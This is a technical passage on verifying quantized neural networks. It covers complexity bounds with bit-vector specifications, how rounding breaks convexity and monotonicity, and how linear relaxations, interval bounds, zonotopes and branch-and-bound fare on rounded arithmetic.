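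The number of places can be exponential in the number of exponent bits. With 8 exponent bits it is at most 255, but with 40 it can exceed a trillion. Alsmann and colleagues therefore get a PSPACE upper bound only if the exponent width is constant and the mantissa alone can grow. They consider this a reasonable model of hardware, where the range of the numbers often stays the same while the precision varies. For example, 16-bit bfloat16 and ordinary 32-bit floating point both have 8 exponent bits.

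For exponent width E, their proof mistakenly stores only the last E mantissa bits of each neuron, although alignment can require up to 2^E − 1. Both numbers are constants, so the state size is still polynomial.

If the exponent width can grow too, the upper bound is NEXPTIME, because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess an exponentially long input and run the network on it. The lower bound is still PSPACE. Alsmann and colleagues suspect the problem may be harder than PSPACE, but leave open whether alignment can be used to prove NEXPTIME-hardness or whether another algorithm needs only polynomial memory.

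### Network or specification?

The two papers point to different causes for the jump from NP to PSPACE. Henzinger and colleagues argue that, since the specification language alone is in NP, "the additional hardness really comes from the quantized neural networks". Alsmann and colleagues' results suggest that the specification is responsible, because with binary widths the reported complexity rises only when bit-vector specifications replace linear ones.

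Each paper varies one part of the problem and holds the other fixed. Henzinger and colleagues start with a bit-vector specification and add a network, while Alsmann and colleagues start with a network and change the specification. In both cases the jump coincides with whatever was added last, but the hardness proof needs three things at once:

| What the proof needs | What it is for | What happens without it |
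|---|---|---|
| Width in binary | Room for exponentially many cases in one value | NP-complete, because inputs are short |
| A network that moves bits | Links between different cases | NP-complete, because a few bit positions are enough |
| Bitwise operations in the specification | A check of all cases with one equation | The proof fails, and Alsmann and colleagues report NP-completeness |

The middle row applies only if the network does nothing except copy its inputs, in which case verification amounts to satisfiability of the specification. Removing the bit-shift from the layer is not enough, because a network can still add x to itself, which moves every bit one place to the left. Fröhlich and colleagues show that such short shifts are enough for PSPACE-hardness.

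The last row is the least certain. Without bitwise operations, the strongest known lower bound is NP-hardness, but the published proof that the problem is in NP has a gap.

### With shifts of any length, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete

In the 2021 network model, shift amounts are written in binary, so a network can output a value alongside copies of it shifted by any distance. This makes verification NEXPTIME-hard. Neither paper states this result, but it follows from published theorems.

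The derivation starts from a bit-vector formula of the kind that Kovásznai and colleagues use to encode explicit dependencies. To turn it into a verification problem:

1. Give the network one input for each variable of the formula.
2. For each variable v, add an output neuron that copies v.
3. For each distance c by which the formula shifts v, add an output neuron with weight 1 on v, bias 0 and bit-shift c. Its output is v >> c.
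4. Replace each shift in the formula by the corresponding output, and use the result as the output condition.

The clamp changes nothing, because a shifted N-bit number still lies between 0 and 2^N − 1. Some input meets the output condition exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The formula's shifts must go to the right because layers shift only in that direction, and negating the masks meets this requirement.

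As an example, take again the formula that requires e₁ (which may depend only on u₁) and e₂ (only on u₂) to differ exactly when u₁ and u₂ are both true. The network has four inputs of four bits each: E₁ and E₂ for the truth tables, and V₁ and V₂ for the negated masks. The output condition consists of five equations:

- V₁ >> 1 = NOT V₁, which forces V₁ to be 1010
- V₂ >> 2 = NOT V₂, which forces V₂ to be 1100
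- E₁ AND NOT V₂ = (E₁ >> 2) AND NOT V₂, so that e₁ cannot depend on u₂
- E₂ AND NOT V₁ = (E₂ >> 1) AND NOT V₁, so that e₂ cannot depend on u₁
- E₁ XOR E₂ = NOT V₁ AND NOT V₂, which is the formula itself

The network has a single layer of eight output neurons, one for each of the four inputs and one for each of their shifted copies. No input satisfies all five equations, because the formula is false.

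This network is much simpler than the one in the 2021 proof, because it has no copying gadgets and no neuron reads more than one input. For 30 universal and 30 existential variables, it needs at most 990 neurons: 60 for the masks and their shifted copies, and up to 31 for each truth table. The width is 2^30 bits and the longest shift is 2^29 places, and each of these numbers can be written in at most 31 binary digits.

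Together with the upper bound, this makes verification with bit-vector specifications NEXPTIME-complete in this model. The result removes the doubt in Lechner's phrase "potentially harder", because quantized networks with binary widths, binary shift amounts and bit-vector specifications are provably harder to verify than idealized networks with linear specifications.

The PSPACE upper bound of Alsmann and colleagues is consistent with the hardness result because their networks have to express a shift as a fractional weight. A shift by 2^29 places would then make the instance more than 500 million digits long.

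### The weight 1/3 hides a long shift

A short rational weight can still have a very long binary expansion. The number 1/3 is 0.010101… in binary. In a fixed-point format with f fractional bits, where f is even, it becomes

(1 − 2^−f) / 3,

whether one rounds down or to the nearest value. With f = 4, for example, it becomes 0.0101, or 5/16.

Now let u be a non-negative integer. If a network multiplies 3u by the rounded weight, the result is u − u·2^−f. This number fits the format exactly, so no further rounding takes place. Subtracting it from u leaves u·2^−f, which is u moved f places to the right. For f = 4 and u = 5, leaving out the sign bit:

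| Value | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 0101.0000 |
| 3u | 15 | 1111.0000 |
| 3u × 5/16 | 4.6875 | 0100.1011 |
| u − (3u × 5/16) | 0.3125 | 0000.0101 |

With f = 1,000,000, the same few neurons move u by a million places, as long as the format also has enough integer bits for 3u. The weights are still 3, 1/3, 1 and −1.

The automaton method does not work for this network. The automaton starts at the right, so it reads every digit of the shifted copy before it reaches the first integer digit of u, and it has to store all of those digits to compare the two. If u can be any m-digit number, then any automaton for this network needs at least 2^m states, so describing one state takes at least m bits. With binary widths, m can be exponential in the size of the instance.

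Alsmann and colleagues base their construction on the claim that the carries do not grow with the width. This is true for integer weights and for weights whose binary expansions end after a polynomial number of digits. But multiplying an input by 0.0101…01 means adding about f/2 shifted copies of it, and the automaton needs many of the input's earlier digits to compute the next digit of the sum. The appendix proves that one can compute any single digit of a fraction, even the billionth, in polynomial time, but this gives access only to the digits of the weight, not to those of the input.

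In exact arithmetic, the weight 1/3 causes no trouble because y = x/3 is equivalent to 3y = x, which can be checked with a small carry. Rounded arithmetic can avoid the trouble too if it keeps the weights as exact fractions and rounds only the products. Then y is x/3 rounded down exactly when 3y + r = x, where r is 0, 1 or 2 units in the last place. The carries stay small, and the same method works for any fraction p/q. The PSPACE upper bound therefore holds for weights with short expansions and for arithmetic that rounds only results. The lower bound also holds in both cases, because its proof uses no fractional weight except ½.

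If the weights can be any fractions and the network rounds them first, as in Alsmann and colleagues' definition, the problem may even be NEXPTIME-hard. The idea is to write a computation with 2^n steps and 2^n memory cells into a few very long numbers, with one row for each step. If f = 2^n, the hidden shift lines up every cell with the same cell one step away, and shifts by one place line it up with its neighbours. A bit-vector specification can then check all the steps at once. This is only a sketch, and a full proof would have to deal with signs, overflow and the ends of rows. If it can be completed, the PSPACE bound cannot hold for this definition, even with a better automaton, unless PSPACE equals NEXPTIME.

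The example does not carry over to floating-point numbers with a constant exponent width, because u·2^−f is too small to represent once f is large. But the proof for that case reuses the fixed-point argument about carries, so it also needs a repair.

### Linear specifications at very large widths

The weight 1/3 also causes a problem for Theorem 6 of Alsmann and colleagues, which says that verification with linear specifications stays NP-complete even if the width is given in binary. An input can then have exponentially many bits, so guess-and-evaluate does not work directly. Their proof instead uses the argument for idealized networks. They reason that a large enough format contains the short solutions of the exact linear program for the right activation pattern, so guessing a short input is enough.

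However, the exact linear program describes the idealized network and can have different solutions from the quantized one. Consider a network that computes

y = x − 3·(x·⅓).

In exact arithmetic, y is always 0, but in the fixed-point format it is x·2^−f for every non-negative integer x that fits. The exact linear program with the constraint y ≥ 1 therefore has no solution, although the quantized network reaches y = 1 at x = 2^f. For example, when f = 4 and x = 16, multiplying x by 5/16 gives 5, tripling that gives 15, and 16 − 15 is 1.

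The opposite error is also possible. If the input condition requires x = 1 and the output condition requires y ≤ 0, the linear program has a solution with y = 0. But the quantized network returns 2^−f, which is positive, so no input satisfies both conditions.

These examples show that the proof is incomplete, but the theorem may still be true. The missed solution, 2^f, has f + 1 binary digits but can be described in a few symbols. Perhaps every solvable instance has some solution with a short description. A proof of membership in NP would have to show this, and also that such a solution can be checked without running the network digit by digit, which could take exponential time. Until then, we know only that the problem for linear specifications at binary widths is NP-hard and in NEXPTIME.

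None of this affects networks whose width is fixed or written in unary. The NP-completeness proofs for these networks do not use the exact linear program, and the weight 1/3 causes no problem because, once rounded, it has only as many digits as the format allows.

### How many cases fit into eight bits?

The reduction from quantified formulas needs a width of 2^k bits for k "for all" variables. At the widths that real hardware uses, there is room for only a few:

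| Width in bits | "For all" variables that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 32 | 5 |
| 64 | 6 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 |

Deciding quantified formulas with three "for all" variables is not PSPACE-hard unless NP = PSPACE, however many existential variables the formulas have. Such a formula can be expanded into one copy for each of the eight settings of the "for all" variables, with a separate copy of each existential variable for each setting of the "for all" variables it depends on. The result is an ordinary satisfiability formula about eight times as long, so the problem is in NP. Encoding 20 "for all" variables, however, would require every value in the network to be 128 kilobytes long.

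Henzinger and colleagues write that their theorem sheds some light on why bit-precise tools handle much smaller networks than tools for idealized ones. But it cannot explain why instances like the one in their own experiments are difficult. The theorem's hardness comes from bit widths that grow without limit and from bitwise conditions on whole values. Their network has 6-bit values, which leaves room for two "for all" variables, and its specification is an ordinary robustness property, which only compares outputs.

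Treating the width as a variable would not change this in practice. To find the widths up to 64 bits at which a network has some property, an engineer can check each width separately. That takes 64 verification problems, each in NP or coNP.

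## How rounding breaks convexity and monotonicity, and what linear relaxations lose

Once we know which ReLUs are active, an idealized network computes a linear function, and linear programming can complete the verification. A quantized network still rounds after every layer, even when all its ReLUs are active, so the function it computes is generally not linear.

Rounding down with a bit-shift preserves order, since s ≤ t implies ⌊s / 2^k⌋ ≤ ⌊t / 2^k⌋. For any integer c, the condition ⌊s / 2^k⌋ ≥ c is also equivalent to the linear inequality s ≥ c·2^k. Rounding can break convexity or monotonicity when a later layer or the output condition adds, subtracts or compares several rounded values.

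### A network that alternates between 0 and 1

Consider a network with two hidden neurons, one that copies the input x and one that computes ⌊x / 2⌋. The output neuron combines them with weights 1 and −2:

y = x − 2·⌊x / 2⌋.

In exact arithmetic, x − 2·(x / 2) is 0 for every x. On integers, the quantized network alternates:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⌊x / 2⌋ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
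| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No sum in this network is negative or too large for the clamp, so the network has only one activation pattern. In an idealized network with a single pattern, the inputs that meet a linear output condition form a convex set. Here, the condition y ≤ 0 holds at 0 and 2 but not at 1, so the set is not convex. With an 8-bit input, the condition has 128 separate solutions.

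This is worse than having to find integer solutions of linear inequalities, because the even numbers between 0 and 255 are not the integer points of any convex set. Any solutions in the earlier example with four clauses and no rounding would have been the integer points of a convex set.

Comparing two output scores can have the same effect. Suppose that, for an integer input x, one output neuron computes ⌊x / 2⌋ and another computes ⌊(x + 1) / 2⌋. The first output is at least as large as the second exactly when x is even.

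Rounding can also break monotonicity. Without rounding, the output within one activation pattern rises, falls or stays constant as one input grows, so its maximum over a box of inputs is at a corner. The network 2x − 3·⌊x / 2⌋ would equal x / 2 without rounding, but on the integers from 0 to 4 it gives 0, 2, 1, 3, 2. The maximum is 3, while the end points give only 0 and 2. This example needs a negative weight, because if all weights are non-negative, every step preserves order and so does the whole network, with or without rounding.

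The number of flat pieces grows exponentially with the input's bit width. The alternating network has 16 for a 4-bit input, 32 for a 5-bit input and 256 for an 8-bit input. An idealized network with one hidden layer would need more than 250 ReLUs to go up and down as often as the 8-bit version. Henzinger and colleagues say that techniques based on linear programming become extremely inefficient because a rounded activation function has exponentially many flat pieces.

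The number of pieces matters mainly to methods that treat each piece as a separate case. With an integer variable r, two inequalities describe a bit-shift of any length:

2^k·r ≤ s ≤ 2^k·r + 2^k − 1.

The difficulty then lies in requiring r to be an integer.

### Overflow and sums in hardware

If a register wraps around on overflow, even a single addition fails to be monotone. In an unsigned 8-bit register, 254 + 1 is 255, but 255 + 1 is 0. Addition remains monotone if the register saturates, meaning that it stays at 255 on overflow. Ordinary 8-bit networks avoid the issue by keeping their sums in 32-bit registers.

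Floating-point hardware can break monotonicity even without overflow. Mikaitis (2023), in *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders*, proved that a sum is monotone if the hardware adds the terms in any order and rounds correctly after every addition, as the IEEE 754 standard prescribes, or if it adds all terms exactly and rounds once at the end.

However, some AI chips add several numbers at once in a cheaper way. They align all terms with the largest one, cut off the digits that no longer fit, and bring the result into standard form only at the end. Mikaitis proved that such a sum can fall when one of its terms rises, provided that there are at least four terms. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, adding eight products of 1 × 1 to a ninth number gave these results:

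| Ninth number | Exact sum | Sum on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 33,554,430 | 33,554,438 | 33,554,436 |
| 33,554,432 | 33,554,440 | 33,554,432 |

The second number is 2^25, where the smallest step the adder can represent grows from 1 to 2, so each of the eight ones is too small to change the sum. Mikaitis expects the same behaviour from several other chips, including Google's TPUv4i and Tesla's Dojo, based on what is known about their design.

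A verifier that computes an upper bound by adding the largest possible terms would be wrong on such hardware. Integer layers don't have this problem because their sums are exact.

### More bits can make a network more or less robust

Robustness is not monotonic in precision, so a network that is robust at one bit width can fail to be robust at a larger one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) show this with a network of seven neurons in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*.

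The network has one input, a, and two outputs, and it chooses the class with the larger output. One output repeats a. The other ignores a and computes a constant through a chain of neurons that each cut off the digits that don't fit. All weights and biases are multiples of ½, so even the lowest precision represents them exactly.

| Step | 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
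|---|---|---|---|
| Start with ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Subtract from 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With three fractional bits, no digits are lost and the result agrees with exact arithmetic.

For the input 1.5, the constant output wins at every precision. An attacker who can change the input by up to 1 can raise the output that repeats a to 2.5, which beats a constant of 2 but not 3 or 4. The network is therefore robust with one fractional bit, vulnerable with two and robust again with three. For the input 4.5 and changes of up to 2, the network is vulnerable with one fractional bit, robust with two and vulnerable again with three. The output that repeats a wins before the attack, and the attacker can lower it to 2.5, which still beats 2 but not 3 or 4.

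Cutting off digits makes a positive number smaller, and extra bits can only reduce this loss. The subtraction in the third step reverses the direction of the error, so the final result can be too high or too low. Rounding to the nearest value can produce errors in both directions without a subtraction. For example, 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three (if ties round up).

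Giacobbe and colleagues found the same effect in a trained classifier for MNIST digits with 890 neurons. Some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10, while others were vulnerable at 7 bits and robust at 8. They also compared exact answers for the quantized networks with what Reluplex reported about the idealized one. On 244 images, the idealized answer was wrong in the following share of cases:

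| Width in bits | Idealized network robust, quantized network vulnerable | Idealized network vulnerable, quantized network robust |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The first row probably overstates the role of attacks. The 6-bit network classified only 73.4% of these images correctly without any perturbation, compared with 94.7% for the original network, and the misclassified images seem to count as vulnerable. At 10 bits, an attack nearly always existed for both networks or for neither, but the same attack did not always work on both. Of the roughly 20 images on which both were vulnerable, about four had an attack that worked on the idealized network but not on the quantized one.

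Precision sometimes has a more regular effect. In a second experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues measured how much changing only a student's gender could change a network's prediction of a maths score. The largest possible change was 21 points at 6 and 7 bits, 16 points at 8 bits and 15 points at 9 and 10 bits.

Still, because a network can lose and regain robustness as the width increases, an engineer cannot use binary search to find the widths at which it is safe.

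### The triangle shrinks, but the band around a rounding step does not

A linear relaxation replaces a nonlinear step with linear inequalities. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the tightest choice is a triangle:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The triangle contains the graph of the ReLU and some input-output pairs that the ReLU never produces. It is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −ul / (u − l). If z ranges from −h to h, the height is h/2, so halving the range halves the maximum error. Once the sign of z is known, the triangle collapses to a line segment and the relaxation is exact.

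For the bit-shift r = ⌊s / 2^k⌋, the corresponding shape is a band:

s / 2^k − 1 < r ≤ s / 2^k.

Its height stays at about 1 even as the range of s narrows, so the error is small relative to a wide range but not to a narrow one.

Suppose k = 6 and s can be any of the 2m integers around 128, where the output jumps from 1 to 2. The next table compares the largest vertical gap in the tightest relaxation of the bit-shift with the gap for a ReLU whose input is between −m/64 and m/64, a range of nearly the same size after rescaling.

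| m | Possible sums | Gap for the ReLU | Gap for the bit-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 to 191 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 112 to 143 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 124 to 131 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 126 to 129 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 127 and 128 | 0.01 | 0 |

The gap for the bit-shift is 1 − 1/m. It disappears only when two possible sums remain, because a straight line can pass through any two points, or when the range contains no jump, because the output is then constant. Splitting the input region therefore tightens the relaxation of a ReLU much sooner than that of a rounding step.

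### The best relaxation of rounding and clamping

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) relaxes rounding and clamping together. It represents the possible values of the neurons as a zonotope, where each neuron is a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Weighted sums of neurons are then exact, and the shared variables capture how neurons depend on one another. Each nonlinear step adds one new variable for its error.

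The step in question rounds x to the nearest integer and then clamps it to the range from 0 to C. If x lies between l and u, Debbas and colleagues enclose the result y in a strip:

λx + μ − e ≤ y ≤ λx + μ + e.

Here λ is the slope, μ is the offset that centres the strip, and e is the error. Let p be l rounded to the nearest integer, and let q be u rounded in the same way but never more than C. The slope and error depend on where the range of x lies:

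| Range of x | Slope λ | Error e | Example with C = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Always rounds to 0 or less | 0 | 0 | −9 to −2: exact |
| 2. Always rounds to more than C | 0 | 0 | 17 to 20: exact |
| 3. Stays between the limits | 1, or 0 if p = q | ½, or 0 if p = q | 3 to 10: λ = 1, e = 0.5 |
| 4. Crosses both limits | the smaller of C / (u − ½) and C / (C − l − ½) | (C − λ(C − 1)) / 2 | −5 to 20: λ = 0.77, e = 2.12 |
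| 5. Crosses only the lower limit | q / (q − l − ½) | λ(½ − l) / 2 | −5 to 10: λ = 0.69, e = 1.90 |
| 6. Crosses only the upper limit | (C − p) / (u − p − ½) | λ(u − C + ½) / 2 | 5 to 20: λ = 0.69, e = 1.90 |

Rounding matters most for small ranges. On the range from −5 to 10, which is the fifth case, a strip around an ordinary ReLU has an error of 1.67, and rounding adds only 0.23. On the range from −0.6 to 0.6, rounding raises the error from 0.15 to 0.5.

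Debbas and colleagues prove that no strip with a non-negative slope can be narrower. In the third case, if p and q differ, the range contains a point such as 3.5, where y jumps by 1 while x barely changes. The difference y − λx then also jumps by 1 for any slope λ, so the strip must be at least 1 unit high and e must be at least ½. A slope of 1 achieves this minimum.

Further inequalities, such as y ≥ 0 and y ≤ C, can cut off parts of the strip. Debbas and colleagues use up to four extra inequalities per neuron to obtain the convex hull of the graph, which is the smallest convex set that contains it and therefore the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron. In their experiments, two inequalities per neuron gave bounds less than 0.6% wider than the full set did and made the analysis 35% to 46% faster.

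The proofs allow x to be any real number between l and u. In an integer layer, x can take only certain values, so a tighter relaxation exists when very few of them lie in that range, as with the sums 127 and 128 above. Otherwise, any method that replaces each rounding step with a convex set cannot avoid the gap of about one unit.

### Half a unit per neuron adds up

Even if the relaxation of every neuron is as tight as possible, the relaxation of the whole network can be loose. Consider a quantized network that computes

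y = 2x + 1 − 2·⌊x / 2⌋ − 2·⌊(x + 1) / 2⌋

for integers x from 0 to 254. One of x and x + 1 is odd, so exactly one of the two divisions loses half a unit. The two rounded values always add up to x, and y is always 1.

A relaxation treats the two rounding steps separately. It limits the loss in each step to between 0 and ½, but omits the constraint that one step loses nothing whenever the other loses ½. It therefore allows every value of y from 0 to 2 and can't prove that y ≥ 1, although this is true. In exact arithmetic, y would be 0, so verifying the idealized network would wrongly show that the property fails.

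The same thing happens on a larger scale in an ordinary layer. Suppose each of a neuron's inputs may be off by half a unit, where one unit is the distance between neighbouring representable values. An input with weight w contributes an error of up to |w|/2. If the neuron has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, these errors can add up to 5 units, and the neuron's own rounding adds another half. The bound grows by the same rule in every further layer, as long as no clamp cuts it off:

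| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound in units | 0.5 | 5.5 | 55.5 | 555.5 |

An 8-bit neuron has only 256 possible values, so the bound for the fourth layer rules out none of them. The actual error is usually far smaller because many of the rounding errors cancel. If they behaved like independent random numbers between −½ and ½, the typical error in the second layer would be about 0.4 units instead of 5.5.

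A loose relaxation is still sound because it contains every input-output pair of the quantized network. Any property proved for the relaxation therefore also holds for the network. But a failed proof doesn't show whether the property holds, because the counterexample may exist only in the relaxation.

### Intervals pass through rounding unharmed

A simpler approach keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, calculate these limits layer by layer:

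1. For the upper limit of a sum, use the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. For the lower limit, do the opposite.
2. Apply the bit-shift to both limits.
3. Apply the clamp to both limits.

The neuron from the beginning has weights 90 and −45, bias 20 and a bit-shift of 6. If x₁ lies between 90 and 100 and x₂ between 36 and 40, the neuron's sum lies between 6,320 and 7,400, and its output between 98 and 115. These bounds are exact because the neuron reaches them at (90, 40) and (100, 36).

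The last two steps, rounding down and clamping, lose nothing because both are monotone. The method doesn't need to add a half-unit error for rounding, and rounding may even reduce a narrow enough range to a single value. The method also works for other monotone activation functions.

Intervals lose precision elsewhere because they ignore all dependencies between neurons. For the network whose output is always 1, they give a range from 0 to 255, while the linear relaxation gives 0 to 2. They give the same useless range from 0 to 255 for the alternating network, whose output is always 0 or 1.

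Lechner and colleagues address this by using the intervals during training, so that the network learns weights that keep the limits close together. An image is certifiably robust if the lower limit of the correct class is above the upper limits of all the others. They report that their method outperformed earlier ones for training and certifying robust quantized networks, although low precision made training difficult.

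Intervals can also prepare the ground for an exact solver. Henzinger and colleagues use them to find neurons that never reach one or both ends of the clamp. They can then leave out the corresponding cases when they translate the network into a bit-vector formula. On a 6-bit MNIST classifier, they checked 391 robustness properties:

| Method | Properties decided |
|---|---|
| All techniques | 318 |
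| Without interval analysis | 107 |
| With interval analysis but without simplifying the clamps | 88 |

The intervals helped mainly by removing cases. Using them to shorten the bit-vectors made little difference, and the solver still decided 315 properties without the shortening.

### Which method is tighter depends on the width and the region

Lechner and colleagues consider linear relaxations less suited to quantized networks because rounded functions consist of flat pieces. Measurements support this at very low precision but not in general.

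*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) compares the two approaches on a related task, trying to prove that the outputs of a network and its quantized version differ by less than a given amount on every input in a region. The tool first runs a fast analysis, using either intervals or symbolic linear bounds that allow for half a unit of rounding error per neuron. If this fails, it passes an exact integer program to a solver.

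In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They let each input change by up to 3 steps of 1/256 and tried to prove error bounds between 0.05 and 0.4. The table gives the average width of the computed error range and the number of bounds proved, out of 25.

| Width in bits | Error range, intervals | Error range, symbolic | Proved, intervals | Proved, symbolic |
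|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 145.7 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 0.01 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.01 | 0 | 25 |

At 4 bits, one unit is ¼, and the half-unit rounding errors grow from layer to layer until the linear bounds are useless. Each extra bit halves the unit, and at 8 bits the symbolic mode tightens the bounds far more by preserving dependencies than it loosens them by adding rounding errors. The interval mode gets worse as the bit width grows, probably because fewer ranges round to a single value.

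The symbolic mode also proved fewer bounds on a deeper and wider network. On 8-bit MNIST networks, it proved 136 of 150 bounds for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, but only 27 for a network with four layers of 1,024. In a broader test that left out the largest networks, it settled 60.2% of the tasks alone, and adding the integer program raised this to 88.6%. The 39.8% of tasks left after the symbolic stage include false bounds, which a relaxation can never refute, so that figure does not measure how often relaxation fails to prove a true bound.

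Debbas and colleagues tested their relaxation against the symbolic mode on ten collision-avoidance networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, all around the same input. They analysed the idealized and the quantized network separately and subtracted the results. The next table gives the average width of the error range for three methods. The constrained zonotope method includes the extra inequalities, so it requires solving linear programs at the end.

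| Largest change to an input, in steps of 1/256 | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The plain zonotope took 1 to 3 milliseconds per analysis, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.7 seconds for the other two methods. Constrained zonotopes were much tighter for the two smallest regions and clearly looser for the other three. Their advantage came mostly at the lower bit widths. For changes of up to 6 steps, their error range at 6 bits was 5.1 wide, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. At 10 bits, QEBVerif's range was slightly narrower, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

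Even the best average widths in this table are large compared with the error bounds of 0.05 to 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues set out to prove.

For changes of up to 19 steps, the zonotope results varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so rounding can hardly explain why they are so loose there. A more likely cause is the idealized network, whose ReLUs have no upper limit. Their relaxed ranges can grow from layer to layer, whereas the clamp keeps every hidden neuron of the quantized network below 4.

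## Why branch-and-bound loses its easy cases

When a linear relaxation is too loose to prove a property, a branch-and-bound verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and relaxes each one again. This always finishes on an idealized network, because enough splits make every case linear. On a quantized network, the same splits can leave an integer program that is hard to solve.

### How it works on an idealized network

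A recent example is DRG-BaB, which Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, built into the verifier α,β-CROWN. To prove robustness, it has to show that the margin, the correct class's score minus a rival's, is positive for every permitted input. It starts with a list that contains only the whole input region and repeats these steps:

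1. Take a region from the list and compute a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin there.
2. If the minimum of this function is positive, the property holds in the region, so drop it.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the linear function is lowest. If the margin is not positive there, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that could still be active or inactive, and put both cases on the list.

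If the list becomes empty, the property holds. Step 3 takes little computation because a linear function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner. At that corner, each input is at its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and at its upper limit if its coefficient is negative.

The choice in step 4 determines how quickly the search ends. Li and colleagues look at how much the relaxation overestimates each ReLU at the failed counterexample. Suppose one ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 18 and is 8 at that point, while another's ranges from −4 to 4 and is 0. The relaxation allows an output of 9 instead of 8 for the first and 2 instead of 0 for the second. The second ReLU has the narrower range but the larger error, so it is the better one to split.

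A ReLU needs no relaxation once the sign of its input is known. In a network with n ReLUs, at most n successive splits settle every sign, and a linear program can then decide the case. If the case still has a negative bound, one can construct a counterexample from it, as Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*.

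For example, the idealized network

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x

is 0 for every x. If x lies between −100 and 100, relaxing the two ReLUs separately allows values up to 50, reached at x = 0. A single split at 0 settles both signs. For positive x the formula becomes x − 0 − x, for negative x it becomes 0 − (−x) − x, and both are 0. One split is enough however wide the range of x is.

### What remains when the signs are known

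In a quantized network, the clamp has three cases: the output is 0, at the upper limit or in between. In the third case, a neuron with weighted sum s and bit-shift k has an output y with

y ≤ s / 2^k < y + 1, where y is an integer.

Fixing each neuron's case removes the clamps but not the rounding, so the remaining problem is an integer program. Solving it can be NP-hard even for a network with one linear layer.

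A verifier could drop the requirement that y is an integer and solve the resulting linear program. If the program has no solution, the case contains no counterexample. But if the program has a solution, that solution may contain fractional values that the network never computes. A verifier that splits only on signs then can't settle the case, because it has neither a proof nor a counterexample and every sign is already fixed.

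To finish, branch-and-bound must also split on a neuron's integer values, for example into y ≤ 2 and y ≥ 3. The splitting always ends because there are finitely many values. However, an 8-bit neuron has 256 of them, so settling it can take up to 255 splits, compared with one for a ReLU.

### A constant function that takes 128 cases

The rounding network from the previous section whose output is always 1 is a bad case for this method. One can write it as

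g(x) = (x − 2·⌊x / 2⌋) + ((x + 1) − 2·⌊(x + 1) / 2⌋).

The first bracket is 1 when x is odd and 0 when x is even, and the second does the opposite. Suppose we want to prove that g(x) ≤ 1 for every integer x from 0 to 255. No sum in the network is negative or reaches the upper limit, so all the signs are known from the start. But relaxing the two rounding steps separately proves only that g(x) ≤ 2.

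Splitting the range of x hardly helps. If only 4, 5 and 6 remain, the rounded values are:

| x | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⌊x / 2⌋ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ⌊(x + 1) / 2⌋ | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A convex relaxation of the second rounding step must contain the midpoint between the step's values at x = 4 and x = 6, so it allows 2.5 at x = 5. The relaxation of the first step allows the correct value there, which is 2. With these two values, the relaxed output is 11 − 2·2 − 2·2.5 = 2. When the verifier runs the network on x = 5, the second step gives 3 instead of 2.5 and the output is 1, so the counterexample is false.

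The same happens for any three consecutive integers, with the two steps swapped if the first integer is odd. Every longer interval contains three consecutive integers, so its bound is also 2. Both relaxations become exact only when an interval contains at most two integers, and the bound then falls to 1.

The proof therefore needs at least 128 intervals, only half as many as the 256 runs it would take to test every input. Each additional bit doubles the number:

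| Bits in x | Intervals needed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 128 |
| 16 | 32,768 |
| 32 | 2,147,483,648 |

Splitting on a rounded value instead of x makes no difference. For instance, the condition ⌊x / 2⌋ ≤ 2 is equivalent to x ≤ 5.

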